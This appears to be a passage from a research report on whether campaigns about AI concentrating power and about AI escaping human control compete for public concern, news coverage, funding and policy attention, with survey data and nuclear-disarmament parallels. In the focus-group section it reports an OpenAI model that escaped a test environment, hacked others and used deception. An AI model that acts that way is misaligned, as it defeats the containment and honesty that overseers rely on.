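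Political views had little to do with how worried participants were overall, but more conservative participants were somewhat less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Travis M. found no such link for the other 14 concerns, which included concentration of power and authoritarian control. Political views account for only about 5% of the variation in answers about inequality. Still, a conservative audience may respond differently to a campaigner who talks about inequality than to one who talks about concentrated power, even if both have the same companies in mind.

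### Testing the two framings directly

More recent British studies come closer to the power-concentration framing but don't measure whether hearing about one danger changes concern about the other. *UK Compass*, which draws on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults, compared people's preferences between ways of presenting AI regulation, including one about reining in billionaires' power over technology. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 adults that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms.

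A direct test would randomly assign people to read about concentrated power, about loss of control, about both, or about AI news that mentions neither. Everyone would then rate and rank the two dangers, say whom they blame, and answer the same questions again some weeks later. People who read only about concentrated power should end up less concerned about loss of control than people who read the neutral news if the two worries compete, and more concerned if they reinforce each other. Comparing people who read both warnings with people who read only one would show whether a campaign can combine the warnings without weakening either.

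## Does one framing take news coverage, money and official attention from the other?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people may be able to worry about two dangers at once, but news space and foundation money are limited, and some critics think the two framings compete for them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes this view to Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar of digital surveillance. They hold that talk of an imminent takeover by superintelligence diverts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

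As with present harms, warnings about loss of control take attention from concentrated power only if it receives less attention than it would have without them. A falling share of coverage is not enough to show this. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one year, including 20 about corporate power and 5 about loss of control. The next year it prints 300, including 45 about corporate power and 60 about loss of control. Corporate power's share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but the number of stories about it has more than doubled. If the newspaper would have printed 60 stories about corporate power without the warnings, the warnings crowded some out. If it expanded its AI coverage only because the warnings alarmed its editors, the warnings probably increased coverage of corporate power.

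### What people searched for in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance worker who leaned towards the existential-risk side checked the claim that existential risk distracts from other AI harms against new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of prominent critics, and grants. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher after that spring's extinction warnings than in the months before. The critics gained followers at least as fast as before.

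General excitement about AI could have raised every kind of search, so the analysis also used a statistical model to remove that effect. Interest in existential risk was then associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer searches for copyright. Both effects were modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

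This is weak evidence, as its author admitted. The model is valid only if nothing except general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, but a single news event could easily affect both. The data also cover only a few months after the warnings. The analysis grouped concentration of power with many other "current harms", so it can't show what happened to that subject in particular.

### News coverage

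News coverage of AI's dangers has grown so much that one danger could get more stories without another getting fewer. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. AI coverage may instead be displacing coverage of other subjects. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) compared more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that AI stayed at around 10% of coverage while climate change received very little.

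Loss of control seems to have received a fairly small share of this coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported harm from AI. Among the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, a category that includes concentrated power. Only 20.0% covered the failures and limits of AI systems, a category that includes both misalignment and ordinary malfunctions. In news from 27 countries, existential risk was the fifth most common of six kinds of AI risk. Shen sorted the Wall Street Journal's recurring topics into seven domains of risk, but no topic fitted three of them well enough to track, including the domain containing misalignment. Loss of control therefore can't have taken much coverage from other risks,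 although a few front-page stories may influence politicians more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

The two framings may also be reaching different readers, in which case their stories would not compete for space in the same newspaper. Allaham and colleagues found that strongly right-leaning American outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm less than strongly left-leaning ones (25.7% of articles against 36.7%). When right-leaning outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to focus on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots.

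Many stories fit neither framing. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautionary after ChatGPT appeared, but that journalists also mentioned unspecified "AI risks" more often.

The rise and fall of extinction warnings is another rough test. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) observed that people had moved on from the subject since 2023. It returned to the mainstream in September, but Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before then, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If extinction warnings had been suppressing anger about other harms, that anger should have grown while the warnings got less attention, and it did. But AI was also spreading through workplaces and data centres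 were being built near people's homes, which could explain the anger just as well.

Both kinds of warning compete with good news about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared English-language news from 2022 to September 2024 and found that stories of innovation were more prominent in China, India and the Middle East than in North America, where cautionary stories were unusually common. Even in North America, articles about AI were less often negative (about 33%) than articles on other subjects (41%). Much of the caution there seems to come from a general habit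 of reporting bad news.

### Money

Critics of AI safety research have complained that it draws funding and talented students away from work on present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) record this complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary* and note that some people on the other side deny any such imbalance.

Public grant records show no decline in money for the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the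 August awards are weak evidence of how warnings issued that spring affected funding, but funding continued to grow. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years to give the public more influence over AI.

On the other side, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in 2025 on a call for technical research on AI safety. Both sides could therefore raise large sums at the same time. These figures don't show which side has more money, because one is a five-year pledge by ten foundations and the other is one programme of one funder.

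Funding for work on AI's social effects does not necessarily go to people who study entrenched power. 80,000 Hours found only one round of grants on the danger of entrenched power, worth $4 million. The Future of Life Institute ran a programme of the same size in 2024. If the two are the same, a group best known for warning about loss of control paid for much of the early work on concentrated power.

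### Summits and safety institutes

The strongest case that one framing takes official attention from the other comes from the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. That division of work is reasonable, provided those processes receive comparable effort.

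People who feared loss of control gained influence elsewhere too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who warns of existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also notes that the Center for AI Safety helped draft California's SB 1047. These examples, like the change in EU language that Kayser-Bril describes, show that officials listened to one group, but not that they stopped listening to another.

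Later summits gave less prominence to loss of control. The Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety. The closing statement of France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 emphasised access, sustainability and jobs. It also called for avoiding market concentration, which is closer to the power-concentration framing than anything on Bletchley's agenda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had seven themes, including safe and trusted AI and wider access to AI resources. Most of the others concerned growth, science, skills and social benefits.

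Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was told to test for national security risks and help American companies compete.

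Official priorities of security and growth displaced concern about concentrated power more than concern about loss of control. The British institute dropped bias from its work but kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it helped launch a £15 million fund for alignment research. A government can treat an uncontrollable system as a security threat, but few governments that want leading AI companies of their own will treat those companies' size as one. In the United States, supporters of both causes lost a policy when President Trump, whose administration wanted faster development, rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered both extreme risks and civil rights.

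### What experts and large companies worry about

Experts on AI risk appear to be about equally concerned about the two dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. Of the experts, 23.5% chose power centralisation and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if they had chosen at random.

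Experts had to choose between risks, so their answers could have revealed competition that separate ratings would hide. But the totals cannot show whether the same people chose both risks. "Dangerous capabilities" is also an imperfect match for loss of control, because it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design that could cause mass harm through human misuse as well as misalignment.

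Experts who knew each subject rated the two risks as similarly severe. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 18% for power centralisation and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities if organisations took no new measures. With practical, affordable measures, the estimates fell to 11% and 12%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so these are not estimates of extinction.

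Large companies rarely mention either risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of the same 24 risks. The table compares the experts' five most common top concerns with the risks the 100 largest companies acknowledged.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three | Largest 100 companies that acknowledged it |
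|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 0% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | 12% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | 0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 4% |

In their own documents, 41% of these companies acknowledged discrimination and 2% acknowledged misalignment. Among the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment. This is some evidence against the theory that AI companies talk about rogue machines to avoid talking about present harms. But the theory is mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed when the researchers drew their sample. Companies also have a legal reason to mention discrimination, since people can sue over it. They have little reason to describe their own power as a risk, and their shareholders may consider it an advantage.

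Companies are silent about these two dangers even though they show interest in AI risk in general. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of company annual reports mentioning any AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

### Are the research communities really separate?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. They studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, classifying papers by their keywords and authors by their papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Given the sizes of the two groups, random pairing would produce around 50%.

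That figure probably exaggerates the division. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both subjects, and Roytburg and Miller classed them as "mixed". Their separate figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if every collaboration involving a mixed author is excluded. If that is how it was calculated, the figure reflects a real gap between specialists but leaves out half of the people who publish regularly in the field. But the links between specialists do seem fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors joining the two sides, though that share was still 53% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

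"Ethics" in this study mostly means fairness, accountability and transparency, so the study provides little evidence about researchers who study concentrated power. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* and Forethought's report on coups appeared, and they excluded the blogs and think-tank reports where much of this debate takes place.

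The two communities agree on more than a reader of their publications would expect. Bristow and colleagues observe that both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for many of AI's dangers and support many of the same policies. They disagree most about how likely AI is to escape human control. A researcher who considers that risk negligible will regard any money spent on it as wasted, even if their own grants are growing.

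## Which framing moves people to act?

Campaigners need people to sign, march or vote, and worry alone does not make people do so. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the American magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

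Voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI among their top two priorities. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. So about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 other voters, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

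Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed abortion rights, was unpopular, but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The poll offers some support for his view, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic three months after this poll, so AI may rank higher now.

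In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, though its importance had risen the most over the previous year. The slides also show why questions about worry can mislead. That month, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job at all. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so some people were probably reacting to the mention of AI.

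Someone can rank AI as the most important issue and do nothing about it, or sign a petition on an issue they consider minor because it takes a minute. Most research on AI messages measures worry or support for a policy, but not whether people act.

### Picking the most and least compelling message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

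Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Harm to children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
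| Inequality | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The simplest score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of times people saw the message. The message about jobs scores (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Picking "most" and "least" forces people to choose between messages, whereas someone who rates them one at a time can call them all very persuasive.

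In the real survey, jobs came first and children second, with weapons in the middle. Participants more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. So neither framing came first, and the top two themes were closer to present harms. Results varied somewhat by age. Inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and existential risk came fourth out of six among those aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

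These scores measure which messages people prefer, not how many people would act. The four scores in the example add up to zero, and they would be the same whether every message persuaded all ten people to join a protest or no message persuaded anyone.

Each theme also had only three messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero. One badly written message could have hurt inequality or existential risk in the same way. Inequality is also a poor substitute for concentration of power, which worried people more than inequality did in the Clearer Thinking survey.

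Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But they chose the messages, and the foundation's earlier research had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules, such as testing before release, that also protect against catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could achieve only smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

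Even the winning theme may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as political. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### From saying to signing

One experiment came closer to measuring action because people could sign a real petition. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some participants read a short speech by a fictional politician, and a control group read none.

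The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, said the benefits would be "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The speech thus combined a warning about jobs with a mild version of the power-concentration framing. An optimistic speech promised new jobs and higher productivity, and a balanced one mentioned both possibilities. None of the three mentioned loss of control.

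Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% said they would sign. The table shows how each speech changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Said they would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
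| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic speech made people want politicians to do more but did not make them more willing to sign anything. Its effect on demand for intervention varied by country, from 10.8 points in Italy to 2.7 in Germany, where the result could be due to chance. The line about tycoons may have contributed little, since support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies rose slightly after all three speeches, including the optimistic one, which did not mention tycoons.

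About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign the petition. When the survey ended with a link to it on Change.org, only 320 people signed, about 3% of the sample, or roughly one for every 15 people who had said they would. Leaving a survey for another website and signing in public takes some effort, but real campaigns require at least that much. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to speeches, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic speech changed how many people signed.

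The speech may have failed to mobilise people partly because many already agreed with it. Before reading anything, about two thirds of participants expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene.

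People over 65 were an exception, as the pessimistic speech made them 6.7 points more likely to say they would sign. They were one of a dozen subgroups examined, so this could be chance, but Trippenbach's survey also found the strongest response to messages about jobs and children among people aged 65 and over.

### Short messages and long arguments

The loss-of-control framing may need more time than a short message allows. In *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) played five recorded messages about AI policy to British adults, who moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened to show how persuasive they found each message, then rated it afterwards. Unnamed philanthropic donors paid for the research.

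The "runaway risks" message, which called for keeping AI under human control, had the lowest average rating both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end of the recording (66.1). People rated it higher once they had thought about it, and it overtook a message about innovation and growth, which finished last at 67.1. "Alarmed Populists", Stone's name for a very worried group with little trust in government, eventually gave the "runaway risks" message 77.

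The highest final ratings went to messages about paying creators whose work trains AI (75.4), an independent regulator (72.7) and a say for workers and unions (72.2). The message about creators accused billionaire-led American firms of robbery. Stone concludes that the best messages name who is responsible, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. That is plausible, but the five messages differed in too many other ways for the ratings to prove it.

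The message about a regulator fits both framings. It proposed a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, which people worried about loss of control also want. Support rose by 11 to 18 points in every group as the recording reached this proposal. People may accept the remedy even if they find the danger far-fetched. In focus groups in April 2026, one participant compared talk of losing control to the panic over computers in the year 2000. Another said that you could just pull out the plug, a view that gives no reason to oppose a law requiring an off switch.

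A longer argument can change some people's minds about the danger itself. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour. Soares, of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

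These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone took action afterwards. Few campaigns can get an hour of a typical voter's time.

### Evidence from a real incident

An event can make a remote danger believable much faster. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

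Between the rounds, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped an isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings in the script with this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Conservatives who had earlier dismissed future dangers as conjecture now found them plausible. The incident provided the credible evidence that Benford and Snow consider important.

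The revised script began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then described the incident and moved on to future dangers, including people using AI to gain control over others and AI threatening humans by itself, so the script used both framings. It ended with specific rules, such as government testing and a way for companies to turn off AI in a crisis.

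The second script also differed in acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and in replacing a weak claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the point about dehumanisation. The incident probably accounts for much of the script's effect, but these groups cannot isolate its contribution or show which of the two future dangers persuaded people more. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor.

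Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people of an extreme danger to win their support, though belief in the danger might still make people push harder for the rules. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly.

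### Distrust of companies and support for regulation

The warnings from company heads may have failed with conservatives partly because many people distrust the industry. Trippenbach's group and Stone asked about this, as did Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests which messages raise support for Democrats, and the AI Policy Institute, a US group that researches AI and public opinion about it. Their results broadly agree even though they have different sponsors.

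| Poll | Who ran or paid for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues, five countries, June 2025 | Seismic Foundation | 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind; 33% thought they did |
| Stone, UK, December 2025 | Unnamed philanthropic donors | 85% wanted strong laws to make AI safe; 10% preferred to trust companies |
| Blue Rose Research, US, March 2026 | No sponsor named | 67% distrusted government and technology leaders who say AI will not cause widespread job losses; 26% trusted them |
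| AI Policy Institute, US, June 2026 | The institute itself | 62% wanted government to lead on safety standards; 24% wanted companies to lead |

A university poll unconnected to any campaign also found the public pessimistic about AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate at reading medical scans, 81% would still want a human involved.

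People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust the government. In Britain, 80% of people distrusted the government's ability to control AI. A campaign that blames companies may therefore convince people of the problem but leave them doubting that a petition to the government would achieve anything.

Support for regulation is also high when pollsters mention loss of control. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Democrats (87%) and Republicans (82%) hardly differed. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one combined a claim about danger with a demand for action.

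The institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred the standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Most seem to want enforceable rules, and many would accept a ban only if the alternative were no regulation. Voters give up nothing by answering this way, which helps explain why such large majorities support regulation when only 6% name AI as a top issue.

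The power-concentration framing also does well when people have to choose between two messages. According to Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the online version of Stone's report, 63.5% of people preferred reining in billionaires' unchecked power, while 27.1% preferred supporting business and engineers. Reining in billionaires won among Green voters (90% to 6%) and supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK (55% to 34%), while Conservatives split almost evenly. But the alternative was a pro-business message, so the result does not show that warnings about billionaires are more persuasive than warnings about rogue AI.

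Stone also compared two versions of the attack on billionaires. One said they were using AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other said they were using it to control people's lives and the country. The report says the control message did slightly better among the most populist groups, but its figures are mixed. Among Alarmed Populists, 91% chose regulation over a pro-innovation argument when the message was about wealth, and 85% when it was about control. Among "Market Optimists", who are friendlier to AI companies, the shares were 31% and 42%. The control message may persuade some people who don't object to others getting rich, but the groups are so small that these differences are weak evidence.

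An economic message can also affect which party people support. In experiments covering more than 1,000 videos, Blue Rose Research found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One example warned of mass unemployment and promised guaranteed jobs, health care and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires. These experiments took place within surveys, so they did not test whether the effect lasted until an election.

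Many of the most worried people are already politically active. In the year before the British survey, 57% of Alarmed Populists had signed a petition, as had 53% of "Pragmatic Sceptics", who use AI heavily but are deeply concerned about it. About a quarter of each group had contacted their MP, while 45% of Market Optimists had taken no political action. Diffusion's figures cover political action in general, not only action on AI. Campaigners using either framing may therefore find it easier to persuade people who already sign petitions to sign one about AI than to mobilise people who have never signed one.

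## What happened when nuclear disarmament campaigns faced the same choice?

Opponents of nuclear weapons also had to decide whether to warn only about a catastrophe or to attack the people and institutions they blamed for the danger as well. They argued about this for decades, and the results of several of their campaigns are now known.

The largest American campaign grew out of a proposal from the late 1970s for a nuclear "freeze", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. David Cortright, who ran the disarmament group SANE at the time, thinks the idea appealed to people because it was simple. It also applied equally to both superpowers, which made it harder for opponents to call it anti-American. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012), more than 70% of the public supported it in polls in 1982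 and 1983.

### What the movement argued about

The sociologist Robert Benford, who studied frame disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement, found that it was often bitterly divided over whom or what to blame for the nuclear threat.

Benford and Snow report that different peace groups blamed the nuclear threat on a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated world order, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both superpowers. Runaway technology resembles the loss-of-control framing of AI, while the defence industry and capitalism are closer to the power-concentration framing.

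What campaigners blamed for the arms race affected whom they could recruit and what they asked for. Bromley and Rosenberg's *After Exterminism* describes a popular suspicion that the arms race had a momentum of its own that neither side's politicians could control. People who believed this could join a movement that favoured neither superpower, while those who blamed the arms industry would regard a freeze as too little because it would leave the industry in place. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes this split. Many newcomers wanted a moderate, election-focused campaign about nuclear weapons alone. Older, more radical peace groups saw the weapons as a symptom and expected a freeze to leave the causes of war untouched.

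The disputes did both harm and good. According to Kretschmer, Benford found that groups at the radical and moderate extremes had the worst conflicts and eventually fell apart. Kretschmer also describes how one set of concerns could displace another inside a coalition. Peace groups helped found Mobilization for Survival in 1977 to coordinate the movement, but local environmental groups worried about nuclear power stations soon became the majority and attracted far more media attention. They pushed the coalition to oppose everything nuclear, while earlier members thought the newcomers had no coherent plan.

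But groups with different aims gave people more reasons to join. Radicals can also make moderates look reasonable. In Texas, moderate feminists won over conservative legislators partly by presenting the radicals in their own movement as a threat. Kretschmer suggests that people often blame quarrels too much for a movement's decline, because activists notice them more once support is falling.

Such case studies show how disputes develop, but they are poor evidence of how much difference the disputes made. Benford (1997) himself complained that framing researchers had neglected more systematic empirical work.

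### A narrower question in California

Californian organisers first drafted a ballot measure that combined a freeze with a demand to move money from nuclear weapons to "human needs". Polls showed it would fail, so they dropped the demand, and the narrower version passed. *The Role of Ideas*, which takes the example from earlier work by Snow and Benford, presents it as a case of an overextended message.

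The official record, *Nuclear Weapons. Initiative Statute* (1982), gives the result as 3,871,345 votes to 3,528,463, or 52.3% to 47.7%. The measure would have lost if about one in 23 of its supporters had voted against it instead, so the demand about money would not have had to put off many people to change the result.

But a growing national movement or a better local campaign could also have won over some voters between the polls and the vote. The organisers also chose respectable advocates. A Nobel laureate in physics, a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defence signed the official argument in favour, while a retired admiral and a former adviser to President Reagan signed the argument against. No Californian voted on the broader version, so the case supports the advice to keep a ballot question narrow but doesn't prove it.

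To win, the organisers settled for a very modest measure. It required the governor to write to the president and other officials, urging them to propose a freeze to the Soviet Union. The state's analysts found that the measure would have no direct effect on public finances.

### The rally of 12 June 1982

The demand the Californians dropped was part of the slogan for the movement's biggest demonstration. On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations special session on disarmament, people marched through New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race — Fund Human Needs". Most accounts put the crowd at about a million, but Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* puts it at around three-quarters of a million. Organisers also delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the US and Soviet missions.

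In HuffPost's *June 12, 1982 and Obama's Trip to Hiroshima*, the historian Vincent Intondi describes how the organisers had fought bitterly over how many issues the march should cover. Groups led largely by the National Black United Front formed the Third World and Progressive People's Coalition, which called for the United States to disarm unilaterally, stop its military aggression in Central America and end racism at home. Harlem Fight Back, one of the groups involved, argued that racism and the arms race were connected, and cited the theft of Native American land for uranium.

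Intondi writes that the official committee, made up mostly of traditional peace groups, did not want Third World groups at the rally. David McReynolds of the War Resisters League insisted the march was not about civil rights. John Collins, whose organisation had helped found the committee, thought many white activists simply did not know how to work with Third World groups. Eventually the two sides met, and by the day of the rally half of its leaders were Black.

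People who have written about the rally disagree about who prevailed:

- In NTI's *Dr. Vincent Intondi on Lessons from the 1982 Disarmament Rally*, an account of a seminar at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Intondi says that the supporters of a broad message won and persuaded the others that disarmament and racial justice were inseparable.
- An organiser who looked back after 40 years in The Nation recalls serious struggles over US intervention and over the inclusion of people of colour in the leadership, and thinks "the best decisions were not always made".
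- Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the member groups, feared that the coalition had taken on too many issues and wasted a chance to win something concrete, according to Kretschmer.

The slogan looks like a compromise. It linked weapons to spending on poor communities, but it did not mention racism or Central America, and a freeze by both superpowers was a much weaker demand than unilateral disarmament. The Black-led coalition seems to have gained more in the leadership than in the main demands.

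Turnout was enormous despite the quarrel. Some 600 groups spread the word, and about 5,000 volunteers helped on the day. Fear of nuclear war was already high, and nobody can say how many people would have come to a march about the freeze alone. But a broad message is probably better suited to a march than to a ballot, because a march can succeed by drawing many committed minorities, each with its own reasons for coming. A ballot measure needs a majority, and every extra demand gives some voters a reason to vote no.

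### The 1963 test ban

An earlier campaign had succeeded by focusing on the most immediate harm. In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested bombs in the open air, and the radioactive fallout reached people far from any battlefield. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen working 85 miles away. In 1959 radioactive strontium began to appear in wheat and milk. SANE ran an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, looked anxiously at a young girl. By late that year, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing.

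In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The treaty dealt with the fallout, but it allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, though the comparison is a little unfair because a temporary halt in testing covered part of the earlier period. Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

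The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose earlier conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came to its 1964 convention.

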